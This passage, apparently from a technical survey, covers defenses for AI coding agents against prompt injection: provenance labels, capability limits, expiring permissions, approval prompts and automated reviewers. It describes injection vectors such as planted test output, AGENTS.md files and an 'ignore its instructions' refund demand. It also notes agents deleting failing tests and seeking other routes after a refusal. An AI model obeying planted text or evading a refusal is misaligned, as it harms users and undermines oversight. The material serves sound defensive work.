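A platform can fix such fields one at a time, by leaving out the ones the model doesn't need and replacing others with identifiers that the harness generates. It can't do this with test output, because the agent needs that output to debug. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much position matters by putting the same malicious text in three places. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the planted action in 8.9% of trials when the text was in a static file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it came back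 as an error after the agent's own action. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

A filter based only on wording would have treated all three cases alike. It would also work poorly on legitimate error messages, which often tell the reader to install something or change a setting.

### Prompting, training and filtering

Model-level defenses instruct or train the model to distrust outside text, or add a classifier that looks for attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defenses, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers. For most of them, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, often in tests against fixed collections of known attacks.

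Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person tries an attack, sees how the defense responds, revises it and tries again. Most of the defenses failed against these attacks more than 90% of the time.

| Defense against prompt injection | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to tell the model which text is which | Above 95% |
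| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

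Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tasks. On its fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against the two prompting defenses and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

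The automated attacks had advantages that a contributor to the developer's repository would lack, such as access to a classifier's confidence score after each attempt. But the contributor could first test attacks on their own copy of the agent. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. As a browser agent, the model withstood the attacks in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites the Claude Fable 5 system card, in which adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable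 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

A model that resists prompt injection in one setting may not resist it in another. According to VentureBeat, all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

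Other researchers' attacks on coding agents have also succeeded far more often than the 0.41% rate. Fu and colleagues put malicious text in live feedback from another team's software, and their attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both products blocked several of the original attacks, but rewording them restored much of the success. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on auto mode, which relies on a second model's review. Rehberger puts the attack's success rate at 80%.

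Fu and colleagues found that general security warnings barely helped. Explicit bans on certain operations stopped many more attacks, but the agents then refused a considerable amount of legitimate work. A team should still choose the more resistant model, because fewer attacks will get through, but it can't treat a published attack success rate as an upper limit, since the rate covers only the wordings and settings that the testers tried.

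### Separating the planner from the reader

Designers can instead assume that outside text will mislead any model that reads it, and limit what that model can affect. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools but never sees outside text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools. When the reading model summarizes an email, the harness stores the summary under a name. The planning model can use that name to have the harness display or send the summary without seeing its contents.

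Planted text then can't add a tool call, but it can still change the values used in the planned calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the reading model may return the attacker's address, in which case the agent sends the document there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as protecting the control flow (which calls run, in what order and under what conditions) but not the data flow.

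CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the process:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. If a step needs information from outside text, the program asks the reading model to extract it.
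3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

In the example, the policy might allow email only to trusted addresses. The address from the notes is tagged as untrusted, so the interpreter asks the user before sending the email. CaMeL's designers call these tags "capabilities", although they describe data instead of granting permission to act, which is what Hardy meant by the term.

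The interpreter sets the tags, so the reading model can't mark its own answer as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes such designs and gives the resulting guarantee that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted.

The guarantee still depends on someone writing sensible policies and keeping them up to date. Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an attacker can learn about private notes by seeing the arguments of a refused call, but that seeing only the tool's name is harmless.

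### Integrity labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, tracks data without making the model write a complete program first. The planner works in an ordinary agent loop, and each piece of data has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. The label of a combination is the "join" of its parts, written ⊔:

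T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U

The label of the planner's context is the join of the labels of everything in it, so one stranger's comment makes the whole context untrusted. Before a consequential tool call, the harness checks that the call came from a trusted context. The policy can also set rules for each argument, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

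With these rules alone, an agent could read one email and then be unable to do anything consequential. FIDES has two ways to avoid this. First, if a tool returns a field that would make the context untrusted, the harness stores that field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name and the trusted fields. Second, the planner can ask a separate reading model about the variable and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries three. Such an answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may accept it as the basis for a consequential call. If the planner reads the variable's contents directly, its context becomes untrusted.

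FIDES labels confidentiality in a similar way, by listing who may read each item. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both.

### Fixing the tests without showing the planner the repository

Under these rules, several decisions in the failing-tests task could be made before the agent reads anything from the repository. The developer's request and private settings would determine which repository the agent works on, which command runs the tests, which folder the agent may edit, how many attempts it gets, and whether and where it uploads the result. The test command should not come from the project's own files, because a contributor could have changed it.

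The harness runs the tests and stores the output in a variable labelled U. To find the likely cause, the planner could use a pattern that Willison describes elsewhere, in which a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant. The harness should refer to the files by number, because contributors also control the file names. The reading model then drafts a change, and the harness writes it to the project folder, reruns the tests, and reports to the planner only whether they passed.

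The test output, the file names and contents, the diagnosis, the draft change and any summary for the developer stay marked as untrusted. The policy could allow the draft in ordinary source files but not in hooks or settings, where it might run automatically. It could also require the developer's approval before an upload. Text in the repository could not add an upload or change the destination.

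This protection assumes that the planner's other inputs are safe. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the user, the planning model and the tools are all trusted in the threat model behind CaMeL and FIDES. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE* that descriptions of MCP tools and marketplace skills reach the planning context today. A malicious skill that passed review would therefore give instructions directly to the planner.

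### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. When there was no attack, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent: 59.0% of the office tasks instead of 75.0%, and 47.6% of the Slack tasks instead of 93.3%. The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks. Others failed because GPT-4o confused variables or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

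More recently, *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) tested several defenses on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Granite, Ministral and LFM families. Thirteen of the models had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, small enough for many people to run locally.

Before the agent reads any outside text, CapLite fixes every action that will change something. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount, object or destination appears in the user's request. CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT instead have the agent's model write a program, policy or plan, which code then enforces.

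| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per task run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

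The two designs that stopped nearly every attack also lost about half of the ordinary tasks. For CaMeL, much of this loss came from small models that couldn't write working programs. On Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs produced no program that the interpreter could execute. The largest Gemma model in the study failed this way in only 3.3% of runs. With CaMeL, it completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 63.4% without a defense. The averages therefore probably overstate how many tasks would be lost by using CaMeL with a leading commercial model.

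CapLite's losses had different causes. In 43% of its failures without an attack, the plan lacked an action that the task turned out to need. Its plans also can't repeat steps or choose between them based on what the agent finds.

Li and colleagues report a much smaller loss for PACE, at most three percentage points. But the version they tested could restore calls that one of its checks had blocked, so their strongest formal guarantee doesn't apply to it.

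### Why coding is harder than email

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. An example is summarizing the three latest emails and sending the summary to a colleague. They classify 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-independent, but only about 57% of its Slack and banking tasks. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions by design.

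Coding often resembles those banking tasks. The agent can't know whether the fault lies in the code, the test or an outdated package until it reads the test output and some of the source, and each fault needs different actions. A project's setup guide also contains instructions that strangers wrote and the agent may legitimately need to follow. A planner that sees only yes-or-no answers could fix a simple error, but it would need a question prepared for every possibility. If it reads the output itself, its context becomes untrusted and the policy starts to block its actions.

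Shell commands are harder to check than emails, because their text contains nothing as easy to check as a recipient. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent read what it needs and instead checks the effects of each command. It labels a command with the join of the labels on the agent's context and on every file and website the command opens. Any file the command writes keeps that label, even in later sessions. A command with an untrusted label can change files in the working folder but not protected ones such as git hooks. It can contact a website only if that site is allowed to receive everything the command has drawn on.

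Kim and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, and on 17 knowledge-work tasks of their own. They ran the attacks on the knowledge-work tasks and assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output once planted text reached it. They ran each system both without approvals and with an approver assumed to make no mistakes.

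| System | Terminal-Bench, no approvals | Terminal-Bench, ideal approver | Knowledge tasks, no approvals | Knowledge tasks, ideal approver | Successful attacks, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 77.9% | 77.5% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Labels that don't extend into the shell | 21.3% | 67.8% | 35.3% | 60.8% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 61.8% | 67.8% | 58.8% | 88.2% | 0 of 40 |

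Extending the labels into the shell let the agent complete most of the coding tasks that it failed under a cruder labelling scheme. Flowsh requested 0.4 approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task, compared with 9.7 for the permissive sandbox when it had to request approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

However, the developer with the failing tests should expect more disruption from Flowsh. For Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues labelled the task files as trusted and public, whereas strangers wrote most of the developer's repository, and a company's code is often private. On the knowledge tasks that combined untrusted and private data, Flowsh completed 6 of 27 runs without approvals and 21 of 27 with the ideal approver. Their configuration also treated package registries as trusted, so Flowsh could label a poisoned package as trusted.

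### When the plan is safe but the data are false

An attacker who can't change the plan can still corrupt the result. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the reading model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can change dates, the wording of messages and CapLite's final answer to the user. Even a yes-or-no answer can be false and send the agent down the wrong branch of a plan the user would otherwise have approved.

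The planted notice about a signing key would still work here, because the reading model could put the attacker's key in the draft change, and the plan allows that draft into the project folder. A contributor's code could also make the tests report success even though the fault remains.

Requiring trusted data for every argument would stop the false key, but it would also stop the agent from editing code based on anything it had read. The policy therefore has to allow untrusted drafts into the project folder. The changed file keeps its untrusted label, which is useful mainly because it lets the harness block upload or release until the developer has read the change and confirmed the new key with someone outside the repository.

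## Authorizing each action the agent proposes

Labelling text by its source limits what untrusted text can make the agent do, but the harness still has to decide whether to run each tool call, refuse it or ask someone.

### Why a command's text is weak evidence

Many harnesses keep an allowlist of shell commands that may run without further approval. OpenClaw compares the text of each command with its list, looks for a stored approval, and then runs the command or stops. By April 2026, this mechanism had 77 advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues trace them to one assumption, that software can determine what a command will do from its text.

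The text of a command doesn't fully determine what the command will do. The shell interprets the text before anything runs, the program named in the command can start other programs, and the meaning of an option depends on the program that receives it. The result also depends on the files on disk, since the same test command runs different code once a contributor has changed the tests.

In February, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed three allowlist bypasses in separate changes. Each change corrected how the filter handled one form of command. One required a new module because the original code could not represent programs of that kind. The filter still relied on predicting what the shell would do, so an attacker only needed to find another form that the developers hadn't thought of.

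Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a checker that interprets a command as the shell would and rejects anything it can't parse. That would be a real improvement, but even perfect parsing of a command that runs tests doesn't show what the tests contain. An allowlist is most useful for narrow operations with predictable effects and least useful for commands that run scripts.

The list also needs protection. In OpenClaw, a client with permission to run commands on the host could use the same route to change the approvals that governed those commands. The fix removed the approval settings from that route.

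### CapScope: permissions fixed before the agent reads

CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues built for coding agents, first predicts which files and commands the task will require. A separate model call makes this prediction from the developer's request and the names of the project's files, before the agent opens any of them. Ordinary code then checks the prediction and turns it into a limit on what any agent may do during the session. Text that the agents read later can't raise this limit.

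The ceiling is a set of capabilities, each written as a pair, Cap[e, φ], where e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test that the arguments must pass. For files, φ resolves links and relative paths, then checks that the path lies inside a given folder. For commands, φ splits the text into separate commands and checks each one's program and first arguments against a permitted list. It also rejects commands that embed the output of other commands.

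Every agent i has its own store of capabilities, Σᵢ, which the harness keeps outside the model's context. When the agent requests tool t with arguments a, the harness applies this rule:

run t(a) only if some Cap[e, φ] in Σᵢ has e = eff(t) and φ(a) = true

Here eff(t) is the kind of effect that tool t has. The agent must already hold a capability that allows this kind of effect and covers the particular file or command. The harness doesn't consider why the model proposed the action or whose text suggested it.

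An agent can delegate part of the task to a sub-agent and request capabilities for it. If D is the ceiling on what the first agent may delegate and C′ is the set of requested capabilities, the sub-agent receives

Σ_sub = {c′ in C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c in D}

c′ ⪯ c means that c′ permits the same kind of effect as c and accepts nothing that c would reject. A permission can therefore be narrowed, for example from a folder to one file in it, but not widened. The harness drops any request that exceeds the ceiling.

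Bouras and colleagues apply this to the planted notice about a signing key. The ceiling lets agents read the project, write in its source folder, and run pytest and a type checker. An orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents, delegates the tests to a runner, which may read the test folder and run pytest but not write anything. A patcher may edit source code.

1. The runner asks to read a test file, and the harness allows it.
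2. The runner asks to run pytest, and the harness allows that too. The output contains the notice telling it to replace the key.
3. The runner asks to write the attacker's key into the source folder. The harness refuses, because the runner has no capability for writing.

A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the last step, because the repair requires editing source code. CapScope gives that permission only to the patcher. The runner could still pass the notice to the patcher through the orchestrator, so the separation helps most when the patcher may edit only the file that contains the bug.

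### What CapScope stopped and what it cost

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. They planted instructions in five places: the README, an agent instruction file called AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment and the test output. The instructions asked for a plausible but unnecessary action, such as running a project utility or writing to a project file. They compared four ways of granting permission and ran each combination three times, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used the model qwen3.5-flash and the same four agents, with no person available to approve anything.

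| Permissions | Runs in which the planted action occurred | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it named familiar dangers, such as reading secret files, while the planted actions were ordinary development work. CapScope blocked most of the planted actions but didn't make the model less likely to propose them. The model proposed the planted action in 34 runs, and the harness refused it in nearly all of them.

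The three remaining attacks all came through AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. According to Bouras and colleagues, such an attack can succeed when a capability is wider than the subtask needs, or when planted text influences how the orchestrator describes a subtask and the sub-agent therefore receives a permission the attacker wants. In both cases, the action stays within the ceiling.

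CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source. In two more, the runner proposed the correct edit but the orchestrator never passed it to an agent that could make it. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. Refusals also slowed the work, because agents often requested the same forbidden action again. The median run took 208 seconds, well below the mean.

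These results cover one model and five small repairs. The experiment did not test large refactors or dependency upgrades, which would make the initial prediction harder. It also did not test attacks through file names, which are a risk because contributors choose the names that the first model call reads. CapScope does not protect secrets, since an agent can combine a permitted read with a permitted write to move data. In interactive use, the developer can approve missing capabilities one at a time, which should recover some of the failed repairs.

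### Permissions that end with the subtask

CapScope's permissions last for the whole session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which withdraws a permission once the reason for granting it no longer applies.

In one example, an agent adds a timeout option to one source file and needs to carry the change into a second. A contract written before the task allows the agent to request access to the second file. When the agent requests it, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference tied to that task, file, kind of access and period. Once the relevant tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle, and any later attempt to use it fails. The signal to cancel has to come from a test run that PORTICO started, from the workflow software, or from an authenticated person, and the model's own claim that it has finished has no effect.

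Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. After the subtask ended, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to reread a file, and the other system allowed all 10. In six other cases, a model received planted instructions to reuse an old permission to write files, change git data or contact a network address. The reuse never succeeded under PORTICO and always succeeded under the other system.

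Such a clean split is expected when only one of the systems can withdraw permissions. It confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. The drawback is clearer in the completion rates. On a set of bounded coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. In a supplementary test on real Python repositories, it completed 31 of 42, while the system that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early and gave the agent no way to regain it.

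Somebody also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. Expiry seems most worthwhile for rare, consequential permissions such as uploading code. If a developer's agent loses access to a source file halfway through debugging, the developer will probably turn expiry off.

### Checks in the compiler and the kernel

CapScope and PORTICO both depend on code in the harness that intercepts every tool call. Two other designs put the check in software that people have examined more thoroughly.

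In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write short Scala 3 programs instead of making separate tool calls. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code can use and records them in the code's type. For example, `String ->{f} Unit` describes a function that takes text, returns nothing useful and may use the file `f`. If the code uses a capability that its type doesn't allow, the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.

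TACIT can protect secrets in a way that checking one call at a time can't. It keeps secret data in a wrapper and lets only functions with no capabilities, such as file or network access, process it. The agent can use these functions to compute something from a secret, but the result goes back into the wrapper. If the agent needs a language model to summarize the secret, it has to use a separate one that the operator trusts.

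Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using planted instructions and openly malicious requests. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 11 malicious tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 8. Writing Scala reduced performance only slightly. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% when writing Scala, compared with 43.3% when using ordinary tools.

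The guarantee doesn't cover external programs that the agent starts. For these, Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of safe commands and a sandbox. A test runner is an external program, so the compiler could control how the agent handles the developer's files but not what the strangers' tests do. TACIT also doesn't prevent incorrect results or leaks through timing.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, moves enforcement into the operating system's kernel. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and machine-checked proofs that, in certain configurations, a program can change only what its capabilities allow. Alhindi puts every agent and every tool in its own isolated compartment. An agent can use a tool only through a channel the designer gave it, and the kernel identifies the calling agent to the tool, so one agent can't pose as another.

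The test used AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks with the model gpt-4o-mini. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when agents had every function available, and 7% of the time when agents had only the functions their task needed. Alhindi also simulated an attacker with complete control of the agent's code, and the kernel stopped 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Without an attack, the share of completed tasks fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi calls this difference insignificant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. The permissions also came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so they fitted each task more closely than a designer could expect when setting them in advance. The prototype ran on an emulated machine in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover, and most existing agent software would need changes to run this way. For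 now, the prototype demonstrates how small the trusted part could become.

### When a permitted call is wrong

Alhindi's main example is a team of agents that pays a firm's suppliers. One agent reads email, one checks invoices, one approves payments and one makes them. Neither of the last two can complete a payment alone. But the kernel will let the approval agent approve a false invoice, because approving invoices is that agent's job and its capability doesn't depend on whether the invoice is genuine.

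The benchmark results show the same limit. Every attack that succeeded under restricted permissions used only functions the task needed. In about half of these attacks, the task was to pay a bill, so the agent needed the function for sending money, and the attack used that function to send money to the attacker.

Permissions that look safe for each agent can also be unsafe in combination. In the supplier team, no single agent could read outside text, see private data and also make changes, but the agents passed text to one another. Alhindi sent the team an email asking it to change a supplier's bank account, and the coordinating agent made the change in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a small parser that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the malicious request reached any agent. A designer can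 find such paths before running the system by drawing a diagram of which agents can pass text to which others.

A business rule can sometimes catch a wrong call. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe a customer-support agent that needs permission to issue refunds, so removing that permission isn't an option. A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. Saboo and Dong put the refund limit in a gateway between the agent and the database rather than relying on a rule in the prompt. The gateway refuses the transaction regardless of the model's output.

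The published demonstration is only a sketch of this. Its check looks for the permitted amount in the text of the database command, so it relies on the same assumption as OpenClaw's allowlist. In a production system, the agent should submit an order number and an amount as separate fields. The system should then look up the order itself and compare the submitted amount with the amount in the order.

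Saboo and Dong also have each agent sign its database changes with its own key. The signatures record which agent made each change, but a misled agent could still sign an incorrect $10,000 refund.

Coding tasks have fewer rules this simple, but some exist. To catch an agent that deletes failing tests, the harness can compare the list of tests before and after the repair and report success only if none are missing. It has no comparable rule for deciding whether a new signing key is genuine, so a person must decide.

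### What a person can verify from a prompt

An approval prompt usually shows a command and asks whether to run it. The developer can check whether the command relates to the request and whether it names a familiar file or address, but it is much harder to judge what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a developer who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

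That study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt lacked the information needed for a sensible decision. Some reports had both problems.

People also stop reading permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but interrupt the agent more often too. Some have evidently moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

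The largest measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. In a more revealing controlled study, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

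Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for its automated reviewer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers on their own machines may well be more careful. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start.

Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the protection. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. Running commands in a sandbox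 reduces the number of prompts, so people can give more attention to those that remain.

### Approving one exact action

An approval is safe only if the harness runs the action the person saw. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option saves time, but its safety depends on how the harness defines a type of action.

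OpenClaw's "allow always" approvals once covered too much. When an operator marked a command "allow always", the harness stored the location of the program that the command used. Some programs can run any command, so approving one harmless command that used such a program could approve every later command that used it. OpenClaw now identifies the program that does the actual work, and stores no approval if it can't.

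A careful harness would record the following with each approval:

- the exact program and arguments, after the harness has resolved every path and link
- the folder, account and destination involved
- a hash of any script that the command runs
- the agent and session that made the request
- an expiry time, and whether the approval covers one use or several

Just before running the action, the harness should compare it with this record and ask for approval again if anything differs, because another process may change a file between approval and execution. Santos-Grueiro requires a similar last-moment check for PORTICO's handles when several requests can run at once. As with Codex's hooks, a hash of the script doesn't cover other files that the script loads.

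A refusal needs a clear scope as well, because agents often look for another way to reach the goal after a person says no. *Let the Agent Do It?* distinguishes forbidding an agent to read a password file from forbidding anything that requires the password. Most permission prompts offer only one "deny" button, which doesn't show which of the two the person meant. The harness could offer both choices and enforce the broader one by withdrawing every capability that gives access to the resource.

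Standing rules avoid repeated approval requests, but they require people to predict future situations. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed designs and 5 commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect, and that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

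### Automated reviewers

Claude Code and Codex can both send an action to a second model for approval. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs start with manual permissions.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code allows reads and searches without review. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and undo them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. The reviewer first makes a quick check that errs toward blocking. If this check flags the action, the reviewer considers the same material again with more careful reasoning.

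The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes tool outputs so that text planted in them can't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer then may not know where a detail in a tool call came from. For example, if the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't see whether the agent looked up the right one.

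After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user. This limits how long a misled agent can keep trying different versions of an action.

Codex's reviewer has a narrower role. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that actions already allowed inside the sandbox continue without review. The reviewer therefore wouldn't examine an edit inside the sandbox that puts the attacker's key in the project. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer refused 7 of them.

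The published error rates vary widely:

| Reviewer and tester | Actions tested | Wrongly approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early version (Anthropic) | 52 real actions that exceeded the request | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, early version (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 2026 (Anthropic) | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
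| Claude Code, 2026 (Apollo Research) | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Synthetic actions that exceeded the request | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code (Yang and colleagues) | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% | 37% |
| Codex (Yang and colleagues) | 84 out-of-scope actions | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code (Yang and colleagues) | 35 out-of-scope actions | 80% | 31% |

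Anthropic and OpenAI each measured how often their reviewers block legitimate actions, using samples of their own employees' work. The last three rows come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the agents routine operations tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services, and recorded the reviewers' decisions. In these small samples, the rates at which reviewers blocked authorized and unauthorized actions were not statistically distinguishable.

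These results differ from the companies' own mostly because the tests covered different kinds of mistakes. The companies mainly tested actions that look dangerous, such as sending secrets to an outside address. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that rule. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approves. A human reviewer with the same information could easily have approved it too. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

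When the reviewers judged the same actions again with the missing rule added to the request, their rates of wrong approval fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These rules came from the benchmark's own answers, so a developer's hurried instructions would probably help less.

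Using a stronger model was less effective. It did not reduce wrong approvals for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, wrong approvals fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage and the harness treats no answer as a refusal. In another set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Comparisons of reviewers therefore need to count both wrong approvals and wrongly blocked actions.

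Anthropic found a related weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Results on prompt injection are better, but they aren't a guarantee. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The same models resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer, so the models account for most of this result. The attacks also targeted an older Claude model and did not adapt to the ones tested. Rehberger's later attack on auto mode usually worked. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that attackers could in some cases mislead Codex's reviewer, and they warn against treating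 it as a security guarantee.

An automated reviewer is still a good replacement for a person who approves everything, but a capability check or business rule is better when it can express the limit, because planted text can't sway it. The developer with the failing tests could write, "Edit only the authentication module, leave the tests alone, and don't upload anything." The harness could enforce all three limits without calling a model, and the reviewer could handle actions those limits don't cover.

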